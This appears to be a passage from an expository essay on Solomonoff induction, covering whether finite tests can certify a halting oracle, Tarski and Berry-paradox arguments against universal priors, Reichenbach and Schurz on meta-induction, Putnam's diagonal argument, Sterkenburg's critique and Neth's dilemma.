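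Friedman (2004), in *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, wanted to "refute this paranoia" by choosing the test machines at random. He would also challenge the second group to name a machine on which the ball fails. Ideally, mathematicians would prove that two balls that both passed the tests could never disagree.

*Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more* (Friedman, 2004) then describes a testing programme, this time with a ball that accepts 200 instructions. Mathematicians agree on a property P(n) of whole numbers that is interesting and very hard to settle. Officials draw 100-bit numbers at random and, for each one, offer a prize for determining whether P holds. A prize takes about a century to win on average, and the solutions involve some of the deepest mathematics ever done. After about 100 trials, people have claimed every prize, and the ball has been right each time.

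Choosing the numbers at random is a good defence against a short list of prepared answers. If the ball were wrong about 3 per cent of all 100-bit numbers, it would pass 100 random trials less than 5 per cent of the time. But an error rate of 3 per cent would mean about 4 × 10^28 wrong answers, and 100 trials would almost certainly miss an error rate of one in a million. The trials also test only the property P. Friedman concluded only that the ball was correct about P(n) for 100-bit numbers, and he left open how to find properties that cover more of what people want to know.

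### Why no finite test can certify an oracle

If the testers ask only whether a machine halts within 10^100 steps, they can catch an impostor with high probability and very little work of their own, as Chow explained in another message, *Re: Crystal Ball Theory/more* (2004). The method uses probabilistically checkable proofs. The device must supply a proof written so that a few random checks will reveal almost any error. But tests can cover only a finite number of steps, and Chow doubted that a similar method could certify that a machine never halts.

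A participant in the 2011 discussion gave a reason to expect this. Aliens who had solved chess could convince us that White can force a win by answering a series of randomly chosen questions, without showing us the winning strategy. But the conversation can go in only finitely many ways, so a program can work through them all and find the answers most likely to satisfy us. The same is true of any test that a program could run and that is certain to finish. Given enough time to prepare, a program can therefore do at least as well on such a test as a real oracle.

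Readers of Dai's 2010 post discussed an impostor that answers "stops" only if some formal system S contains a proof, shorter than 3^^^3 bits, that the program stops. A finite search can find every such proof, so the impostor is computable and has positive weight in M. To expose it, a reader proposed a program, R, that checks every proof in S shorter than 3^^^3 bits. If one of them proves that R stops, R loops forever. Otherwise, R stops.

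If S proves only true statements, it contains no short proof that R stops, because R would find that proof and loop forever. R therefore stops. The impostor also finds no short proof, so it wrongly answers "never stops".

Nobody could confirm this by running R. Even if we cut the limit from 3^^^3 bits to 300, R would have about 2 × 10^90 candidate proofs to check, which would take more than 10^64 years at a billion billion a second. The testers don't have to run R, because they already know from the argument that it stops, but they do have to know which system the impostor uses. An impostor with a stronger system, one that includes the assumption that S proves only truths, could follow the same short argument and answer correctly. The testers could write a new version of R for every system they thought of, but an impostor could still use one they had missed.

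Some problems provably take exponential time, so any machine said to solve one much faster must fail on some input. In *Complexity of refuting Turing machine impostors* (2004), Chow asked the list how long the shortest such input is. Cook's *Reply to Timothy Chow* (2004) showed that it can be quite short. His example is the set of strings w for which the machine with code w does not accept w within 2^k steps, where k is the length of w. Suppose an impostor runs in k^10 steps and is said to recognise this set. We give it its own code as input, padded with unused symbols to at least 59 bits if it is shorter. At that length k^10 is less than 2^k, so the impostor finishes within 2^k steps. Its answer is wrong because the input is in the set exactly when the impostor does not accept it.

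Cook's method requires the impostor's code and time limit, which we can't learn because the aliens' box is sealed. According to a comment in *from the weird math questions department*, every broken oracle fails some test, but no single test detects them all.

### Could the belief be reasonable anyway?

The same comment points out that nobody can fully test an adding machine either, since it might give wrong answers for all numbers above some enormous N. People trust adding machines anyway, partly because they know roughly how one works and can look for the likely faults. They also know that a machine with a secret list of sums would be harder to build than one that adds. One of Dai's readers thought the comparison failed here, because nobody knows of a point at which faking a halting oracle becomes harder than building one. Dai answered that if physics allows oracles, such a point should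 exist, so ruling out one fake after another should raise our confidence that the box is a real oracle.

How far the probability that the box is an oracle should rise depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bea each give the oracle one chance in 1,000 and give the rest to impostors that fail at some level of difficulty. Ann expects half the remaining impostors to fail at each level. Bea expects 1 in n + 1 impostors to survive n levels, so she gives very good impostors much more probability than Ann does.

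| Levels passed | Ann's probability of an oracle | Bea's probability of an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 2.1% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 50% |

If humanity can test only the first 20 levels, Ann ends up almost certain that the box is an oracle, Bea remains sceptical, and no further evidence can settle their disagreement. M differs from both because it gives the oracle hypothesis a starting probability of zero. Ann's belief is reasonable given her starting probabilities, but the tests can't establish that those probabilities are right.

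Some participants doubted that a finite mind could have such evidence. In the thread that Dai began in 2005, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that no evidence such a mind could understand would distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so it should give both the same probability. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagined a bright light in the sky that flashes the answers to halting problems. He argued that a mind unable to solve those problems itself couldn't learn that the answers were true just by watching, and would have to begin with faith in the light.

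Testing can support weaker conclusions, though even these depend on unproved mathematics. In *Re: is induction unformalizable?*, Finney (2005) linked his worry about better algorithms to whether P equals NP. The two are equal if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Dai (2005), replying under the same title, suggested using the box to search for a proof either way. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that if P does not equal NP, an AI with a solar system's computing resources could establish that the box contains either exotic physics or more resources than the rest of the universe. Finney added that a box that solved every problem people gave it would probably be worth the money even if it was a fake.

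### A prior that includes the box

Ann can become confident that the box is an oracle because her prior includes that possibility. Could a formal prior include it too? In the 2009 discussion that Dai started, Demski pointed out that distributions other than M also match every computable predictor. Some of them dominate M, and he mentioned one devised by Schmidhuber.

Schmidhuber's machines can edit what they have already printed, which the machines in Solomonoff's theory can't. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes several kinds, including one that may change its output only to something later in alphabetical order. Even this kind can produce a halting oracle's answers. The machine prints a 0 for each program in a numbered list and runs all the programs side by side. Whenever a program stops, the machine changes that program's 0 to a 1. This is allowed because each change moves the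 output later in the order. Each digit changes at most once, so it eventually settles on the right answer. The same kind of machine can produce omega by printing the rising total and correcting its digits.

The paper constructs a universal prior that dominates the older priors of Solomonoff and Leonid Levin and gives positive weight to a short program for the oracle's answers. If that program is 500 bits long, the prior's total loss on the box's answers is at most 500 bits, however many questions people ask in the fixed order. M has no such fixed limit. If the box keeps answering correctly, the new prior's probability for the complete list of correct answers approaches 100 per cent, and in this sense it can come to believe that the box is an oracle.

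Such a prior is even further from practical use than M. A program can approach M's probabilities from below, but its estimates of this prior's probabilities may rise and fall. Demski noted that if machines may edit their output freely, no series of estimates need converge to the right values. He thought a theorem prover might help by proving, for as many programs as possible, that their output settles down. But anything we ran would be computable, so M would dominate it. Demski still hoped to gain explicit recognition of an oracle when there was enough evidence for one.

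*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) studies which classes of distributions have a member that dominates the whole class. M dominates every distribution that a program can approximate from below. But even a larger prior leaves something out, because every prior gives zero probability to the infinite sequence built to defeat it, as M does to the one Dai designed. Dai argued that some of what a prior excludes or nearly excludes will always have a short description.

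### The argument from Tarski's theorem

In 2005 Dai tried to avoid the need for ever stronger machines by not using machines at all. He proposed weighting objects by their descriptions in the language of set theory, which can express almost everything mathematicians study. With an alphabet of n symbols, each description of l symbols would add n^−l to an object's weight. A halting oracle has a short description in this language, so it would have a reasonable weight.

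Dai's new prior assigns zero probability to a device that correctly reports whether each sentence of the language is true, because the device has no finite description in the language. He thought that people would give it a very small chance. The device has no finite description because, by Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth, no formula in the language is true of exactly the true sentences. If such a formula T existed, we could write a sentence G stating that T is not true of G. G would then be true exactly when T is not true of it, which contradicts the assumption that T is true of exactly the true sentences.

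Dai later restated the argument in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, using second-order logic in place of set theory. One commenter replied that the device might be impossible to conceive of. If it answers questions about the universe that contains it, we can ask whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Neither "yes" nor "no" is consistent, so the correct probability of such a device existing would be zero. Dai replied that his device answers questions only about the logic, and that describing the universe containing it would require a richer language.

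The commenter then tried to define the device inside second-order logic, by having it report which sentences hold in every set that a given theory of sets allows. Dai found a sentence for which this device would print "true" and his own would print "false". The sentence states that the theory's axioms lead to a contradiction. Dai thought it would hold in every individual set, because the theory's own universe is too large to be a set. They ended up discussing whether second-order logic can pick out a largest universe of sets, which both said was beyond their expertise.

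### The argument from Berry's paradox

Berry's paradox concerns "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", a phrase that seems to define the number in fewer than twenty words. Dai's argument replaces definability with probability, which removes the contradiction. It considers x, the smallest number to which a distribution P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. Such a number always exists, because probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most 3^^^3 numbers can have a probability of 1/3^^^3 or more. If the description of x, including the definition of P, takes 1,000 bits, a prior that gives shorter descriptions more probability ought to give x a probability of around 2^−1000, which is far larger than 1/3^^^3.

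Demski asked whether the argument depended on treating description length as the only thing that matters. Dai then restated it in terms of dominance. For each n, let x_n be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^n. Define a new distribution P′ by

P′(x_n) = 1/3^n, and P′(x) = c·P(x) for every other x.

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. (If the same number is x_n for several values of n, we use the smallest of them.) For P to dominate P′, there would have to be a fixed fraction w above zero with P(x) ≥ w·P′(x) for every x. But for every n,

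P′(x_n)/P(x_n) > 3^^^n/3^n,

and the right-hand side grows without limit. No fixed w can work, so P does not dominate P′.

P and P′ diverge quickly, even for an ordinary distribution. Suppose P gives the number k a probability of 2^−k. The first threshold is 1/3, so x_1 is 2. The second is 1 in 7,625,597,484,987, so x_2 is 43. P gives 43 a probability of about 10^−13, while P′ gives it one ninth, nearly a trillion times as much. The third threshold is 1/3^^^3, where the ratio of P′ to P is too large to write out.

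Anyone who can define P can define P′ in almost the same way. Tarski arranged languages in a hierarchy in which each language can define truth for the one below, and Dai placed P′ at most one level above P. If P is M, no program can compute P′, so the result doesn't contradict M's dominance over computable predictors. But M fails to dominate P′, even though a person can describe P′ in a few lines.

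### Does the flaw count against M?

A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* replied that Solomonoff induction would not count the phrase as a description of x, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai agreed, but thought a correct account of induction should count it anyway. He asked how we could be sure that uncomputable physics would never let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Another commenter answered that if such a device existed, we should widen our notion of "computable" to include its output. That would let us accept the device once we had it, but a prior fixed beforehand would still have given x its tiny probability.

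In the 2010 discussion, a reader conceded that every system of description leaves out some possible truth, but argued that this can't then be a reason to prefer one system to another. At some point, the reader said, we have to forbid descriptions from using a certain concept. Finney had made a similar complaint in 2005 about where to stop. He thought it absurd to accept infinities up to Aleph-23, one of the sizes of infinite set, and dismiss Aleph-24 and above as mysticism. He preferred to stay with ordinary programs and accept that oracles have probability zero.

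The Berry argument alone can't count against M, since any replacement will have its own x. But Schmidhuber's prior gives positive weight to the aliens' halting box and M doesn't, so someone who thinks such a box is possible still has a reason to prefer Schmidhuber's.

The argument also applies to people. If a person's probabilities for the whole numbers are definite enough to describe, there is a smallest number to which she gives a probability below 1/3^^^3. When she hears that number described, she may object that it deserves a higher probability. But if she raises it, her distribution changes, and the same description then refers to a different number.

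A richer language also creates a problem, because its descriptions can depend on statements that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. An example in a prior based on set theory is "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1", where the hypothesis concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets. Dai suggested that this description should add weight to 0 if the hypothesis is true and to 1 if it is false. The prior would then have a definite value that nobody knows how to find. He compared this with the question of whether P equals NP, which might also have no proof either way, although people still have to decide whether to look for fast algorithms. He hoped that a single method for handling uncertainty about mathematics would cover both cases, but he didn't have one.

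## Is matching every computable predictor the right standard?

Every prior leaves some device out, but Yudkowsky claimed only that M will predict about as well as anyone whose method a program could carry out. Hans Reichenbach defended induction by a similar comparison in the 1930s. David Hume had argued two centuries earlier that nobody can prove induction will work. Logic doesn't guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and an appeal to past success already relies on induction.

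In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach accepted both of Hume's points but thought that Hume had asked for too much. A doctor who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient still has a good reason to operate if she knows that nothing else could. Similarly, we would have a good reason to use induction if it worked whenever any method did.

### Reichenbach's clairvoyant

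Reichenbach thought the aim of induction was to find how often something happens in the long run. His rule takes the frequency observed so far as its estimate. If the box has answered "stops" 700 times in 1,000, the rule estimates a long-run frequency of 70 per cent. These estimates converge to the long-run frequency if there is one, and Reichenbach argued that otherwise no method could find one. Infinitely many other rules, including Laplace's, converge to the same number, but Reichenbach thought the choice among them mattered little.

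However, a method can predict well even when there is no long-run frequency. Suppose a device prints one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on. The share of 1s swings forever between about one third and two thirds, so Reichenbach's estimate never settles, but a short program predicts every digit. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers this kind of case the most damaging to the argument. He adds that nobody can rule out a clairvoyant who foresees such a sequence.

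Reichenbach replied that if a clairvoyant keeps being right, we can infer by induction that her success rate will stay high. Induction would be our only way of finding out whether to trust her. The same reasoning applies to the aliens' box, since people who don't understand it can still count how often its answers pass a check.

The reply leaves Reichenbach's rule with two different forecasts for the same event. The rule estimates from the device's digits that the next one will be a 1 with probability between one third and two thirds, but it also implies, from the clairvoyant's record, that her forecast is almost certainly right. Reichenbach never worked out how to combine the two, and Sterkenburg doubts that a single rule could both predict the digits and judge the clairvoyant's forecasts.

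### Following the predictors with the best records

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguishes ordinary induction, which predicts events from past events, from what he calls meta-induction, which combines other methods' predictions according to how well each method has done. In *Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2020) claims that meta-induction is optimal among the methods accessible to the person who uses it. A clairvoyant is accessible if she announces her forecasts, even if no program could produce them, but not if she keeps them to herself.

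The simplest form of meta-induction copies whichever method has the best record so far, but deceivers can defeat it. Suppose two forecasters know every answer the box will give, and each forecasts truthfully except when we are copying her. We copy the first, who is wrong, so we switch to the second, who is then wrong. Their records are now level, we go back to the first, and the cycle repeats. We are wrong every time, even though each forecaster is right half the time.

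Schurz can't assume that such deceivers don't exist, because that would make his argument circular. He requires his guarantee to hold even in worlds with demons who work against induction, so he averages the methods' predictions, giving more weight to methods with better records.

Let each prediction be a number between 0 and 1, and let its loss be its distance from the symbol that comes up. Averaging helps because the loss of an average is never more than the average of the losses. While the two deceivers have equal weight, one predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, so we predict ½ and lose ½, which is what each deceiver loses on average. A deceiver can give a false forecast when her weight is high, but the resulting loss lowers her weight.

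Sterkenburg gives the general bound. With K methods and losses like these, the follower's average loss after n rounds exceeds that of the best method by at most about

√(ln K / n),

apart from a constant factor and smaller terms. The bound holds on every sequence, whatever the methods do. Taking the constant as one gives the following limits on the extra loss per answer.

| Methods in the pool | After 1,000 answers | After 10,000 answers | After 1,000,000 answers |
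|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.037 | 0.0037 |

Making the pool a hundred thousand times larger raises the bound on the follower's extra loss by less than a factor of three. The bound is better with log loss, where the total extra loss never exceeds log₂ K bits for a pool of K methods. For a million methods this is about 20 bits, the same bound that dominance gives when each method has a weight of one in a million.

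Averaging is harder when the follower has to predict 0 or 1, because she can't predict ½. She could choose at random, but Schurz objects that this protects her only if the event doesn't depend on her choice. He prefers a group of followers whose predictions average close to the right number. Sterkenburg thinks it is simpler to let one follower state a probability.

None of this guarantees good predictions. If every accessible method does badly, the follower may too, and Schurz accepts that in a world where induction works poorly, it may be only the "best of a bad lot". The same applies to M. A critic of Yudkowsky's view pointed out that if human reasoning is useless for some task, a promise that M will do about as well is worth little.

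To justify ordinary induction, Schurz adds the empirical claim that scientific methods have predicted better than their rivals so far. He concludes that a follower should give them most of the weight. Sterkenburg thinks the argument largely succeeds, but that it needs a very strong assumption about the record of science and justifies following science only for now. In his follow-up, *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction: The Pool of Strategies*, he argues that it also needs a guarantee that still holds when new methods join the pool.

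The aliens' box would be such an addition, and Schurz's follower would have to start treating its answers as another method's predictions. M needs no new entry, because its mixture includes from the start programs that copy one device's output to predict something else. But nobody can compute M's predictions, while a follower with a finite pool can compute her own once the methods have made theirs.

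### Reliability and optimality

Hume's demand and Reichenbach's aim correspond, respectively, to what Sterkenburg calls reliability and optimality. A mixture of all computable probability assignments is reliable if the world is computable, and it is optimal among computable predictors whatever the world is like. None of these assignments describes a world with a halting oracle, but the oracle's owner can still be one of the rival predictors in the mixture. Yudkowsky's answer to Dai is therefore a claim about optimality.

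In a chapter dated March 2026, Sterkenburg finds optimality the more promising claim, and then asks whether anyone could use the mixture. It was compared only with computable predictors because people can use only computable methods. By that standard, the mixture has to be computable too.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that matching every computable predictor can't be the right standard. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to turn induction into a branch of logic with exact rules. Putnam required such rules to eventually detect any computable pattern and to make predictions a person could compute, and he proved that no method can do both.

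In the proof, we build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. If we do this with Laplace's rule for the bent coin, and choose 0 whenever the probabilities are equal, the sequence begins as follows.

| Step | Rule's probability of a 1 | Symbol we choose | Rule's loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
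| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The result is 010101…, which almost anyone would learn to predict within a dozen symbols. After 1,000 symbols, Laplace's rule has a total loss of about 1,005 bits, slightly more than predicting with a fair coin, while a program that prints 01 repeatedly has no loss. M's loss is at most the length of that program.

We could repair Laplace's rule by mixing in the program that prints 01. The mixture would learn this sequence, but it would also be a computable predictor, so the same steps would produce another sequence that it never learns. This happens however many programs we add, as long as the mixture stays computable.

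So no computable predictor can match every computable predictor, but we can build one that matches any particular computable predictor. If we had a program for the human forecaster, we could give it half the weight in a computable mixture and never fall more than one bit behind her. We would need to know her program to build this mixture, whereas M includes it without anyone having to know it.

Other standards, such as calibration, fail for the same reason. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when she gives rain a 70 per cent chance. The statistician Philip Dawid wondered whether a single method could stay calibrated on every sequence, and David Oakes proved in 1985 that none can (Sterkenburg 2018, *Universal Prediction*). An adversary can make it rain exactly when the forecaster gives rain less than an even chance.

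Putnam believed that science escapes his argument. Scientists keep a hypothesis until an observation refutes it, and then adopt another that someone has proposed. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, this procedure will eventually accept and keep it. Kevin Kelly and colleagues replied in 1994 that the procedure depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program could generate every computable hypothesis and nothing else. Carnap's methods could also do as well as Putnam's with the same supply.

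Sterkenburg concludes from Putnam's argument that either there are computable patterns that science can never discover, or science is itself an uncomputable process. In the first case, M will predict some computable sequences far better than science does. In the second, dominance doesn't guarantee that M will predict about as well as science. Carnap avoided the choice by denying that a good method has to detect every computable pattern.

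### Is M optimal in a class that contains it?

M belongs to Levin's wider class, the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. If these were the possible methods of prediction, M would be one of them, and no other could beat it by more than a fixed number of bits.

But each of M's predictions is a ratio of the probabilities of two whole strings, and Sterkenburg uses another version of Putnam's construction to show that no program can approximate this ratio from below.

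Suppose a program could compute estimates of M's conditional probabilities that never fall and that approach the true values. We print 1s until the program's estimate of the probability of another 1 passes one half. This must happen eventually, because M learns the sequence that consists only of 1s. The estimate never falls, so the true probability is also above one half. We then print a 0 and go back to printing 1s until the estimate passes one half again. Repeating this gives a computable sequence in which M gives every 0 a probability below one half. But M learns every computable sequence, so the program can't exist.

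We could widen the class again to include every predictor whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that may rise and fall before they settle. M's probabilities can be approximated this way, so M would be in the class, but it would no longer be optimal. For any predictor in the class, someone with a halting oracle could use Putnam's construction to build a sequence that it predicts badly, and the class would also contain a predictor that gets every term of that sequence right. Sterkenburg finds the same problem with every stronger oracle in the standard series, in which each oracle solves the halting problem for machines that can use the one before.

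M is therefore optimal in a class that contains it, but only if we define the class by how a program can approximate the probabilities of whole strings. Sterkenburg thinks this hardly looks like a natural description of the methods people could use. He also considers whether M is at least the best compromise between Putnam's two conditions, and answers that one could as easily say it fails both. In 2018 he concluded that "Putnam was right", and in 2026 he still holds that there is no universal method of prediction.

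Defending M for its reliability would not restore its special status either. If computability no longer matters, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to the plain mixture of all computable probability assignments. That mixture also learns from every computable source, and its probabilities add up to one without adjustment.

Yudkowsky's comparison between M and a computable person is still correct, since it needs only the dominance inequality. But the person couldn't use M in place of her own method, which is what Sterkenburg's verdict is about.

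### What remains in an approximation

She could try approximating M, but at some point she would have to stop improving the approximation and make a prediction. If a program determines when she stops, the approximation is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could determine that, she has no procedure to follow.

Whether an approximation includes a particular person depends on which programs it has tried. Suppose a program that reasons as she does is a billion bits long. An approximation that tried all programs in order of length would first try about 2^1,000,000,000 shorter ones, a number with 301 million digits. It would also not include anyone who had its code and a faster computer. That person could run the approximation, build the sequence on which it always fails, and predict every symbol of that sequence.

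Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" that real methods should try to approach, and Rathmanner and Hutter also describe it that way. Sterkenburg finds the advice to approximate it too weak to be of much use. For any computable predictor, however poor, we can choose a universal machine and a time limit that make it count as an approximation of M. The advice also gives no way to predict which approximations will do better in the near future.

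Sterkenburg makes a similar point about machine learning. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues reported that neural networks with random settings tend to produce functions that a common compression method can describe briefly, and they noted a resemblance to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be important, but it describes a preference for one kind of simplicity, and researchers still have to find out which data that preference suits.

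### Neth's dilemma

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that two popular defences of Solomonoff induction can't both succeed. One objection to Solomonoff induction is that each universal machine gives a different M. Defenders reply that the choice of machine should matter less and less, because each normalised version of M assigns probability one to all the versions eventually agreeing. Another objection is that M is uncomputable. Defenders reply by recommending computable approximations, but two approximations may disagree forever.

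For example, suppose the first approximation is a fair coin, and the second gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to a program that prints 0s forever. If a 1 ever appears, the two agree from then on. If only 0s appear, the second gives the next 0 a probability of 99.95 per cent after ten symbols, while the first always gives it 50 per cent. The probability that no 1 will ever appear approaches one under the second approximation but stays at zero under the first. Both approximations are crude, but the same can happen with better ones.

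The second approximation initially gave this lasting disagreement a probability of one half. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives probability zero, the first also gives positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and the sequence may differ from prior to prior.

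We could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that agree about what has probability zero. Neth replies that they would then all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance. Solomonoff induction was supposed to assume nothing beyond computability, so ruling out these sequences would give up its main attraction.

A referee suggested another solution, in which someone adopts M as her real prior and uses the approximations to calculate and report her probabilities. Neth grants that this would solve the problem if it were possible. But a person or machine can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, in which case it is unclear what would make M, rather than the approximation, her real prior.

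Under log loss, averaging approximations is a partial remedy that doesn't depend on convergence. If we average two approximations with equal starting weights, the result is computable, and on every sequence it loses at most one bit more than the better of the two. An equal average of a thousand loses at most ten bits more than the best of them. We therefore don't need to choose between approximations we have already built. There is still a computable sequence that the average never learns, so it isn't a universal predictor. Neth thinks this should trouble only those who wanted one. Subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as expressing personal assumptions, never expected all priors to converge.

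### Are people computable?

So far we have assumed that the people in these comparisons are computable. The Church–Turing thesis supports this assumption for any forecasting method that someone could write down, but people also forecast from hunches they can't explain, or by consulting something in the world.

Sterkenburg's example is Paul, an octopus that picked match winners during the 2010 World Cup by moving to one of two marked food containers. Someone who always bets on Paul's choice follows a simple rule, but she can't work out with pen and paper what Paul will choose. Sterkenburg says that to claim all such methods are computable, we would again need some form of the thesis that nature is computable. The optimality argument was attractive because it seemed not to need that thesis.

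In 2009 Dai wondered about a harder case, in which people use an uncomputable device to think. Suppose a woman has a halting oracle in her head and is predicting the omega printer's output. She works out each digit before the printer produces it and loses no bits. M loses about 1,000 bits over the first 1,000 digits, and its regret relative to her grows without limit. She could also work out in advance every symbol of the sequence that Dai designed to defeat M.

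One defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that uncomputable intuitions would be just another part of the environment, which M would learn to exploit. This works if the woman announces her forecasts before the digits appear, because a short program can then copy them, as one copied the first orb's digits to predict the second's. If she instead locks her written forecasts in a drawer, M has nothing to copy. The follower Schurz describes would fail in the same way, which is why Schurz's guarantee covers only accessible methods.

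A critic of the same view questioned whether anyone in the aliens' world could know that people are computable. The usual reason for believing this is that brains obey the laws of physics and a computer could simulate those laws. If a halting oracle turned up, it would show that a computer could not simulate them. The critic argued that we have no independent evidence that minds are computable.

This weakens the case for computable minds but doesn't remove it. The box might depend on an effect that never occurs in brains. Human performance on halting problems also gives no sign of a hidden oracle. Finding BB(5) took decades, but it would have been a routine calculation with a halting oracle.

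No finite record of a person's forecasts could prove that she is uncomputable, because some program reproduces it. Suppose she answers 100 yes-or-no questions a day for 50 years. A table of her answers takes about 1.8 million bits, so M's total loss can exceed hers by at most about that much. But predicting each answer with a fair coin would also lose about 1.8 million bits, so the table gives M no better guarantee than the coin does. Dominance guarantees something useful over her lifetime only if a much shorter program would make forecasts about as good as hers. If her answers were all correct digits of omega from the oracle in her head, no such program could exist.
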